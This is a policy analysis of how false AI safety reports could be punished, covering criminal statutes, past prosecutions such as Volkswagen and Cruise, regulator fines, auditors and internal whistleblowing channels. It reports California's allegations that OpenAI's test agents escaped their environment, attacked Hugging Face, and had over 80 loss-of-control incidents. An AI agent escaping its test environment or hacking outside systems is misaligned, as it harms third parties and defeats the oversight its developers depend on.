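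The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows about it and helps them continue the forbidden work. A head of research who told her team to keep a suspended model running could therefore go to prison, and so could team members who knew of the order and willfully kept the model running. The bill also prevents courts from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement action. As worded, this might stop a criminal defendant from arguing that the order was unlawful, though a judge would probably examine that restriction closely.

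The bill's larger effect on misreporting would come through laws it does not mention. Developers would send the Commerce Department their internal-use summaries, incident reports and responses to outside assessments. A lie in any of these documents would be a false statement to a federal agency under section 1001, and anyone who doctored test records to support the lie could face up to 20 years in prison under section 1519. Today, the equivalent reports go to state officials, and a lie in one of them may not be a federal crime.

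Transparency reports would be an awkward case because developers would have to publish them, but the Commerce Department would normally receive an unredacted copy only if the developer had redacted something. A developer that published a false report in full could argue that it had told the government nothing, even though redacting a single trade secret would have meant sending the same false report to the department. Prosecutors would reply that any report required by a federal statute is a federal matter, and they might well win.

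The bill would also make some individuals easier to prosecute than others. The outside assessor's lead partner would have to sign a statement that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, but no executive at the developer would have to sign anything comparable about the company's own reports. If the assessment and a company report were both false, prosecutors would know whom to investigate first at the assessor but would have to find out who was responsible at the developer.

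Steptoe's selective list of bills, dated August 3, 2026, describes no bill on AI developers as making a false safety report a crime. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require some developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on civil penalties, which Rep. Lieu's office puts at up to $20 million a day for a company that defies a shutdown order.

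The harshest proposal is a later bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would forbid anyone to develop a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness is much easier to prove than knowledge. But the bill targets building and releasing forbidden systems, and would cover a lie about test results only if the lie were part of such a violation.

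In September 2026, senators were separately discussing a duty of care under which, according to Reuters, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A knowingly false answer would be a crime under section 1001 even if the new law contained no criminal clause. It is uncertain whether any of this will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Lau and colleagues report that their AI policy is still unclear.

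### Five prosecutions

There is no direct published precedent for prosecuting a frontier developer over a false safety report. The closest cases involve companies in other industries that test their own products, and a smaller business that lied about testing its AI. In three of these cases, prosecutors used a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge against a company but later drop it if the company pays, cooperates and keeps to the agreed terms.

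| Case | Main charge | What happened to the company | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, driverless taxis | Falsifying records | Deferred prosecution agreement and $500,000 fine (2024) | Prosecutors charged nobody |
| Davis-Besse, nuclear power | False statements | Deferred prosecution agreement and $28 million (2006) | Juries convicted two employees, who got probation, and acquitted a contractor |
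| Volkswagen, diesel cars | Conspiracy, obstruction and false statements at customs | Guilty plea and $2.8 billion criminal fine (2017) | In the United States, an engineer got 40 months in prison and a manager got seven years |
| Boeing, 737 MAX | Conspiracy to defraud the United States (company); wire fraud (pilot) | Deferred prosecution agreement (2021); a judge dismissed the charge in 2025 | A jury acquitted the pilot Mark Forkner (2022) |
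| Kubient, advertising software | Securities fraud | Prosecutors targeted the chief executive | The chief executive pleaded guilty and got a year and a day in prison (2025) |

Cruise's case most resembles a developer's report of a safety incident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Its report described the collision but left out the dragging, which Cruise employees already knew about from video.

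Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and its fine was $500,000. The case shows that leaving information out of a compulsory report to a federal agency can support a criminal charge if the omission makes the report false. The punishment can also be small, since the same fine would be 0.1% of revenue for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which most of SB 53's duties begin.

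In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their reactor lids quickly for cracks. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for early 2002. To justify the delay, it gave the commission a reassuring account of its own past inspections, although deposits of boric acid had prevented inspectors from seeing the whole lid. In March 2002, workers found that the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

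The company acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the system, who had both helped prepare the company's answers to the regulator. Siemaszko maintained that he was a whistleblower whom the company had fired after he pushed for a proper cleaning of the lid. Whether or not that is true, an AI tester could end up in the same position, because managers often ask the person who notices a problem to write a reassuring paragraph about it.

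Volkswagen used software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this by measuring emissions from moving cars, and regulators then questioned the company for more than a year. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement, an employee finally told California officials about the software, against instructions from superiors.

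The evidence against Volkswagen was unusually strong because the deception was written into the software. James Liang, who helped develop that software, pleaded guilty and cooperated. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

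Forkner's case shows how hard it can be to prove that one person lied. He was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX and dealt with the federal officials who decided what training pilots needed. Prosecutors alleged that he hid a change to MCAS, a flight control system that later contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died. Their best-known evidence was a 2016 message he sent to a colleague after the system behaved strangely in a simulator. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)."

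The word "unknowingly" in that message was a problem for the prosecution, since a person cannot commit fraud unknowingly. Prosecutors argued that he learned the truth that day and went on hiding it. The defence answered that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government wanted a scapegoat. Because the charge was wire fraud, prosecutors also had to connect what he told a regulator to a scheme to get money from the airlines that bought the aircraft. The jury acquitted him after a few hours. By then, Boeing had resolved the charge against itself with an agreement that blamed two of its technical pilots.

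Kubient was a far smaller company, but its case is the closest in subject. It sold an AI tool meant to detect online advertising fraud. Its chief executive, Paul Roberts, arranged for the company to record about $1.3 million in revenue for using the tool on another company's data, work that Kubient had not really done. Kubient then told investors about the supposed tests when it sold shares to the public. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Prosecutors could charge him without an AI law or proof that the tool was dangerous, because investors had relied on tests that never took place when they bought shares.

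Companies are easier to hold responsible than individuals. American law generally attributes an employee's crime to the employer if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company, so prosecutors can charge the company once they can prove that someone inside it knowingly lied. To convict an individual, they have to prove what that person knew, which is harder in a large organisation because knowledge is spread across many people. Prosecutors often stop short of convicting a company because a conviction can disqualify it from government contracts and put innocent employees out of work.

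In the Davis-Besse and Volkswagen cases, American courts punished people who had worked closely with the false documents or the software. Kubient was a tiny company, and its chief executive was the only one who went to prison, because he had arranged the deception himself. A frontier developer is more like Volkswagen or Boeing, since the researcher who ran a bad test knows about it but the executive who approved the system card may have read only a summary. Unless a law makes a senior person sign the report, criminal charges are likely to fall on people who had little say over what the company published.

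### Would companies and employees say less?

The main objection to criminal penalties is that they would leave the public with less information, even if they also reduced false statements. Developers publish many details that no law requires, such as examples of failed safeguards and candid remarks about the limits of their tests. A prosecutor could later call any of these statements false, so a company's lawyers could remove them and leave only the summary that state laws require.

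Employees would have their own reason to be careful, because they could go to prison themselves, while a company can treat a fine as a cost. Forkner's informal message to a colleague became the centre of a federal trial. A tester who knows this might stop writing down her doubts, and her colleagues would lose the early warning those doubts provide.

An engineer who took part in a false safety report might hesitate to talk to the company's lawyers. In an internal investigation, the right to keep such conversations confidential normally belongs to the company, which can give it up. The Justice Department treats companies more leniently if they identify the employees involved in misconduct, so what she tells the lawyers may become evidence against her. Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against people who give truthful information to law enforcement, but that does not protect them from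 prosecution for their own part in a false report.

Defenders of criminal penalties answer that a false statement is a crime only if the person making it knows it is false. This is a strong answer for honest mistakes. Juries acquitted both Forkner and the Davis-Besse contractor, which suggests that they take the requirement seriously. Criminal law is more lenient than SB 53 on this point, because a careless claim is not a knowing lie if the speaker sincerely believes it. A good-faith exception in a new criminal law would therefore do little more than reassure people.

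But even people who would never be convicted can fear prosecution. Forkner was acquitted, yet he spent five months under indictment and faced decades in prison if convicted. A company deciding what to publish will consider the burden of an investigation as well as the chance of a conviction. The knowledge requirement also gives executives a reason to avoid learning about bad results. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to show that the executive suspected the truth and chose not to look.

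A required signature would deal with some of this. If a senior officer had to certify that the report includes every test the framework called for, that officer would have good reason to ask the testers whether anything was missing. The certificate would have to cover past facts, which an officer can check. The weakness of SB 1047's early wording was that it covered how a model would behave in future. HealthSouth shows that such a signature does not guarantee a conviction, but it would at least make it harder for everyone in the company to claim that the report was someone else's job.

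Another reply is that the government can be lenient with those who come forward. Under a Justice Department policy revised in May 2025, the Criminal Division will normally decline to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own wrongdoing, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. This gives a developer that discovers one of its reports is false a reason to correct it before anyone else finds out.

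Individuals have less protection from prosecution than companies do. Under a pilot programme begun in 2024, the Criminal Division offers non-prosecution agreements to some participants in corporate crime who provide new information. The programme concentrates on offences such as bribery, healthcare fraud and crimes involving financial institutions, so an AI tester might not qualify. A company's agreement with prosecutors does not cover her, and may require the company to name her.

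Aviation offers a more useful model. Pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not penalise an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. Pilots have used the system for decades even though lying to the agency remains a crime, which is some evidence that people will still report mistakes when false statements carry criminal penalties. The evidence is limited because a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude has usually not deceived anyone, while an engineer who reports a false system card may have helped to write it.

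The objection is therefore stronger against a crime that covers everything a developer says about safety than against one limited to knowing lies in legally required reports, because a company can't avoid those reports by publishing less. Voluntary papers and blog posts could remain subject to civil law. Legislators could also promise not to prosecute junior employees who correct a false report before an investigation starts. That would give the engineer who deleted the bad run a reason to restore it, and the executive who asked her to delete it would have to consider that risk.

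## Fines, investigations and audits by regulators

Regulators can act against a false safety report without proving a crime, and the state frontier laws do not require proof that the developer knew the report was false. As of December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have been fined in the United States or the European Union for misreporting its safety tests.

### Who can impose fines

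| Law or bill | Who can act | What it covers | Maximum fine | Can private persons sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | Large developers' false or misleading statements, missing reports and broken frameworks | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | State attorney general | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
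| SB 315 (Illinois) | State attorney general | Similar to SB 53, plus failure to get the yearly audit | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Knowingly false transparency reports, missing reports, misrepresentations about outside assessments | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests; other breaches of the Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
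| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Claims likely to mislead consumers | Usually none for a first violation | No |
| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Claims that mislead investors | Depends on the conduct and the gain | Yes, investors who lost money |
| Unfair Competition Law (California) | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | Yes, if they lost money or property, but not for fines |

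SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. A developer that repeats one false sentence in a system card, a framework and an interview may have broken the law once or three times. The count would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because the U.S. House text treats each day of a continuing violation as a new one. If a court decided that a false transparency report is a continuing violation while it stays online, a report left up for 100 days could cost the developer up to $100 million. If the violation ended on the day of publication, the maximum would be $1 million.

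For any developer with turnover above €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, because that exceeds the fixed limit of €15 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine itself, whereas American attorneys general have to sue and persuade a judge. The company can challenge the Commission's fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

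*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that private persons cannot sue over a breach of SB 53, although employees who suffer retaliation can. A hospital that bought a model because of a false system card could still sue for fraud or breach of contract, but it would have to prove its own loss. A member of the public who only felt safer because of the system card would have no loss to prove.

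California's Unfair Competition Law gives private persons more scope to sue, letting them seek a court order or their money back if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet the loss requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice, which makes it easier for campaign groups to sue.

The law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match the maximum for one under SB 53. Total penalties can still be large, because a company can commit many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

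### Deception law and investor protection

The FTC can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decision about a product. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. CNA explained that this power could extend to inaccurate claims about AI safeguards.

The FTC used this power in 2024 when it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons. In the settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no fine, and the FTC usually can't get one for a first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from recovering customers' money through the type of lawsuit it had mainly relied on.

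A developer that falsely advertised independent testing of its model would probably get an FTC order to stop. If it then made the same false claim about its next model, the FTC could seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

The FTC's power also depends on whether a false statement matters to consumers. A false statement on a product page is an easy case. A confidential risk summary that a developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services is much harder, because no consumer reads it. A system card falls between the two, since few people read one before subscribing to a chatbot, but a company buying the model for its customer service might. The FTC would have to show that the false passage mattered to customers like these, who may care more about price than about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

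The SEC can bring civil cases against companies that mislead investors, and these are easier to prove than criminal cases. If a company misleads people while selling shares, the SEC can sometimes win by proving only that the company was careless. In 2024, the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that it had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system for picking investments. Investors can also sue, but they normally have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss.

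The case closest to a false safety report is probably the SEC's 2023 lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds over a statement on its website about its security practices. In 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the claim about the statement to continue because investors could read it too, even though SolarWinds had written it for customers. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had broken the law. The SEC could try the same argument against an AI developer over its safety framework, which is a similar document.

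Securities law is least useful when a danger to the public does not threaten the share price. Suppose a developer hides a test in which its model helped a novice with a biological weapon. Investors might care because a disaster or a ban could ruin the company. But the developer could argue that investors expected such risks, or that a single test would not have changed what they paid for their shares.

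### How a regulator would find out

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the test records behind the confidential summaries and incident reports it receives. The law also exempts the summaries and reports from public records requests, so outside researchers can't check them against what developers have published.

The first sign of a false report may therefore come from an employee or from someone the model has harmed. OpenAI itself claims it learned what its agents were doing in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. A bad result in a biological weapons test can stay hidden for much longer because, unlike an intrusion, it leaves no traces on somebody else's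 computers.

In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer.

Officials who suspect misreporting can demand documents. California's attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit, but if a company refuses or sends very little, he has to ask a court to enforce it. The FTC and the SEC also need courts to enforce their demands.

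California's investigation of OpenAI shows how slowly a regulator's investigation can move. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in September as part of a wider investigation of cybersecurity incidents at the company. His office later said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications".

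OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Without seeing the subpoenas and replies, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI withheld documents it owed the state or legitimately objected to broad questions. Either way, Bonta sued without the full account of incidents he had asked for.

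The European Commission has stronger powers than American states. When it makes a formal request, it must state what it wants, set a deadline and warn the company about the fines for a misleading answer. It can also fine a company that fails to answer. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do this. This would let it repeat a suspicious test, which no American state can require under the frontier laws.

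The FRONTIER Act does not give the Commerce Department a general power to demand a developer's test records, and relies more on outside assessors. The department's new Under Secretary for AI Security could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including to reproduce earlier findings, and could see the material supporting that assessment.

All these powers work better when officials know what to ask for. A request for "all tests of the released model" would not cover a bad result from an earlier version. A request for every test since training began could produce millions of records, and the bad result might be one line in a spreadsheet. An employee who can name the test and its date could save investigators months.

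### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Audits could uncover a false report even when nobody has complained. Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act would add a similar audit and a stricter system of federally licensed outside assessors, called "independent verification organizations".

| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large developers, from 2028 | Large developers, within a year of the bill becoming law | Very large developers, within a year of a licensed verifier becoming available |
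| Question | Did the developer follow the required procedures? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the developer's framework and controls good enough? |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the findings | The developer, whatever the findings | The developer hires it; regulations would set rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Necessary records, staff and systems, including unredacted documents | Similar, with continuing access on request |
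| Who gets the full report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| If the auditor misreports | No licence to lose; general fraud law applies | No licence to lose; general fraud law applies | Loss of its licence, or a court order |

In both yearly audits, the developer receives the report, then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials get the redacted version. A verifier would instead send its full report directly to the Commerce Department, so the developer could not tone down the findings before the government read them.

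After finishing a report, the verifier would also have to watch for false statements by the developer. If it found that the developer had told the department something inaccurate or materially misleading about its response to an earlier assessment, the verifier would have seven days to report this. SB 315 has no similar requirement, since its auditor checks compliance once a year.

An auditor would have a good chance of noticing that a developer had left a dangerous result out of its transparency report if the result were in the records the auditor received. But the developer assembles those records, and the auditor might never learn that some were missing. A verifier with access to staff could ask the engineer who ran the test. That access is therefore valuable, provided the engineer feels able to answer truthfully when her employer is paying for the interview.

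The developer would choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor would have a reason to please it. The bans on shared financial interests and on fees that depend on the findings remove the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who reports too many problems may still lose next year's contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and three other economists, suggests that this matters. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes together,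 so the result does not isolate the effect of who paid. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to consider random assignment and central payment, neither of which SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act adopts.

The FRONTIER Act uses the risk of losing a licence to encourage verifiers to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier in doubt would therefore have a reason to report a possible problem. The Under Secretary could also revoke the licence of a verifier that knowingly misrepresented its findings.

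The bill sets no fine for a verifier that lies, even though a developer that lied in response to the same assessment could be fined $1 million a day. The verifier would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt a small testing company. But a verifier that was merely careless would owe victims nothing, though it would risk its business.

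An earlier version of the bill, the Great American AI Act, also included licensed verifiers. The trade group NetChoice objected that aggressive audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replied that going without verifiers was riskier. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Branch's objection is hard to answer because someone has to examine the verifiers before licensing them and read what they submit.

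### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is the closest thing to a case about false safety reports. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

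Bonta brought one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. Neither is a direct claim for a fine under SB 53. This choice of claims makes some sense, because SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The Unfair Competition Law also has no good-faith exception and covers statements about any kind of danger.

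SB 53 could still matter to the case because a business practice that violates another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published safety framework, the same conduct could violate both laws.

California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also wants a court order, which could matter more than the fine for a developer of OpenAI's size. The order would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure places for testing, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

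The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number would help show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading only if the company knew about enough of the incidents when it gave those assurances, or if the assurances were false regardless of what it knew. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

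The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. Its objection about fairness is reasonable, but it does not answer the allegation that earlier statements were misleading. The lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives developers another reason to publish less.

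Four days earlier, four campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no fines. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want the companies to halt further development. That goes far beyond correcting a false report, and a judge may be reluctant to order it. But if the case survives the companies' first objections, the groups could demand internal documents that no private person could get under SB 53.

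No fine under SB 53 has been publicly reported. New York and Illinois could not have imposed fines under their own laws, which take effect in January 2027. In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had previously opposed the law.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation does not imply that they did anything wrong, and no penalty has been reported. Even if the FTC finds deception, an order is more likely than a large fine because the agency's powers are limited.

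Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it can't fine a company for a false safety report. Hawley will also have less influence over the inquiry when his party loses its majority in January, because minority senators normally cannot issue subpoenas.

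The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI only since August 2, 2026. It does not have to publish its requests for information, so a developer may be answering one without the public knowing. No fine under Article 101 is publicly known. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the absence of known fines is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

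### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *‘Robust Internal Control’* (NDTV Profit, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

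The accord therefore creates no penalty for a false safety report, but it could weaken a company's good-faith defence under SB 53. If an external auditor tells a board committee that the company has left bad results out of a system card, the directors can't easily claim later that the omission was an honest mistake.

A public promise can also become enforceable through deception law. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary agreements on transferring personal data from Europe. It could use the same reasoning against a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor. That case would work only if the developer had made a clear claim to consumers and the FTC were willing to embarrass a company over an agreement the president himself had signed.

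### Should federal law replace state law?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would override state law by forbidding states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. It is unclear whether this covers California's SB 53, which is already in force. A developer would argue that states may no longer "enforce" such a law, and California would reply that its obligations are not new.

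The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to all businesses. But the state might lose its power under SB 53 to fine a developer for a false system card.

The three state laws use the same test for false statements and differ mainly in their deadlines, audit requirements and the detail they require in a framework. For safety reports, this similarity weakens the case made by supporters of a single federal law, who argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. Their argument would become stronger if other states adopted laws that conflicted with these three.

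A better argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it would give the public more than it took away. Its daily fines could far exceed those under SB 53, and licensed verifiers would examine the largest developers. Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it is told about serious incidents.

Opponents fear losing state enforcement if federal officials do little. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", the Washington Examiner reported. Some conservatives also oppose overriding state laws, and Representative Chip Roy called doing so a "non-starter".

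In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws through a defence bill, arguing that states must be able to use their existing laws and develop new ones (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). California Attorney General Bonta also opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

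The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in receive reports and sue under the federal law. However, they would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general first, and any federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. The state's case could resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own case and settle it cheaply, which might leave the state with no way to continue.

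The bill's timing could also leave a gap in enforcement. Large developers would have a year after it became law to publish a federal safety framework, but the bill sets no similar delay for overriding state laws. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules before the federal ones began. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties start. The change that Representative Trahan was working on in December, to override only weaker state laws, would also help if it protected existing rules during the gap.

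### SB 3444 and the liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect AI developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February. The protection would cover incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

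The case for this bill is that it would give companies a reason to test carefully whether or not a regulator would catch them. Developers can't fully predict how people will use their models, and without the bill's liability shield, a company that tested responsibly might go bankrupt because one criminal misused its model. The shield would also reward developers for having written rules and following them, which a court can check more easily than whether a model was safe enough.

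The case against the shield from lawsuits is that it could leave the victims of a disaster without compensation even if the developer had been negligent. A developer could follow a weak protocol exactly, publish a truthful summary of weak tests and still qualify. Fear of lawsuits also makes companies and their insurers look for dangers that no protocol mentions, and the shield would weaken that pressure.

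A false report might qualify, because the bill requires a summary of the test results but does not expressly require the summary to be accurate. Victims could argue that a false summary is not a summary of the results. They could also argue that a developer that hid a dangerous result was reckless, because it knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Both arguments are good, but victims would need the developer's internal records to make them, and the developer would ask the judge to dismiss the case before it had to hand over those records.

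Some developers could get the shield without publishing a new report. The publication requirements would not apply if a developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, provided it already had a similar safety protocol.

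A developer using the federal option would have to certify the agreement to the Illinois attorney general. The bill sets no fine for a false statement in that certificate, which is odd given how much legal protection the developer would gain by filing the right documents. If the bill required accurate reports and removed the shield from any developer that knowingly published a false one, it would answer the objection about misreporting but not the one about negligence.

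## Reporting a concern inside the company

Regulators and prosecutors usually learn about a false safety report after the developer has published it. An employee who raises the problem inside the company may get it fixed while the report is still a draft, when correcting it takes only a paragraph. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to have an internal channel for raising such concerns, but it lets them decide most of the design.

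### How a report moves through a company

Most employees with a concern first tell their manager, who fixes the problem or passes it on. Companies add a formal channel for people who don't trust their manager or who got no answer. This is usually a web form and a phone line, often run by an outside vendor.

Someone then has to sort the reports, because a complaint about expenses needs a different investigator from a complaint about a safety test for biological weapons risk. A careful company also checks that it isn't sending the complaint to the person accused.

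An employee who wants to stay anonymous can usually report through the vendor's website without giving her name. She gets a code for logging back in to answer investigators' questions. Confidentiality protects her less, because the company knows who she is and only limits who else finds out. Under either arrangement, the details of her report can give her away. If only three people saw a test result, anyone who learns of a complaint about it can suspect those three.

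The investigator collects documents, interviews people and takes the findings to someone who can act on them, which for a system card means an executive who can change the text or delay the release. The company should tell the employee that it received her report, how the investigation is going and what came of it. The board of directors may hear about a serious case immediately or only in a periodic summary. In a badly run system it may never hear, which matters because no one else inside the company can overrule the chief executive.

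### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can also use it to report a violation of the law's transparency rules, which include the ban on false statements.

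The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, though the law doesn't expressly forbid doing so.

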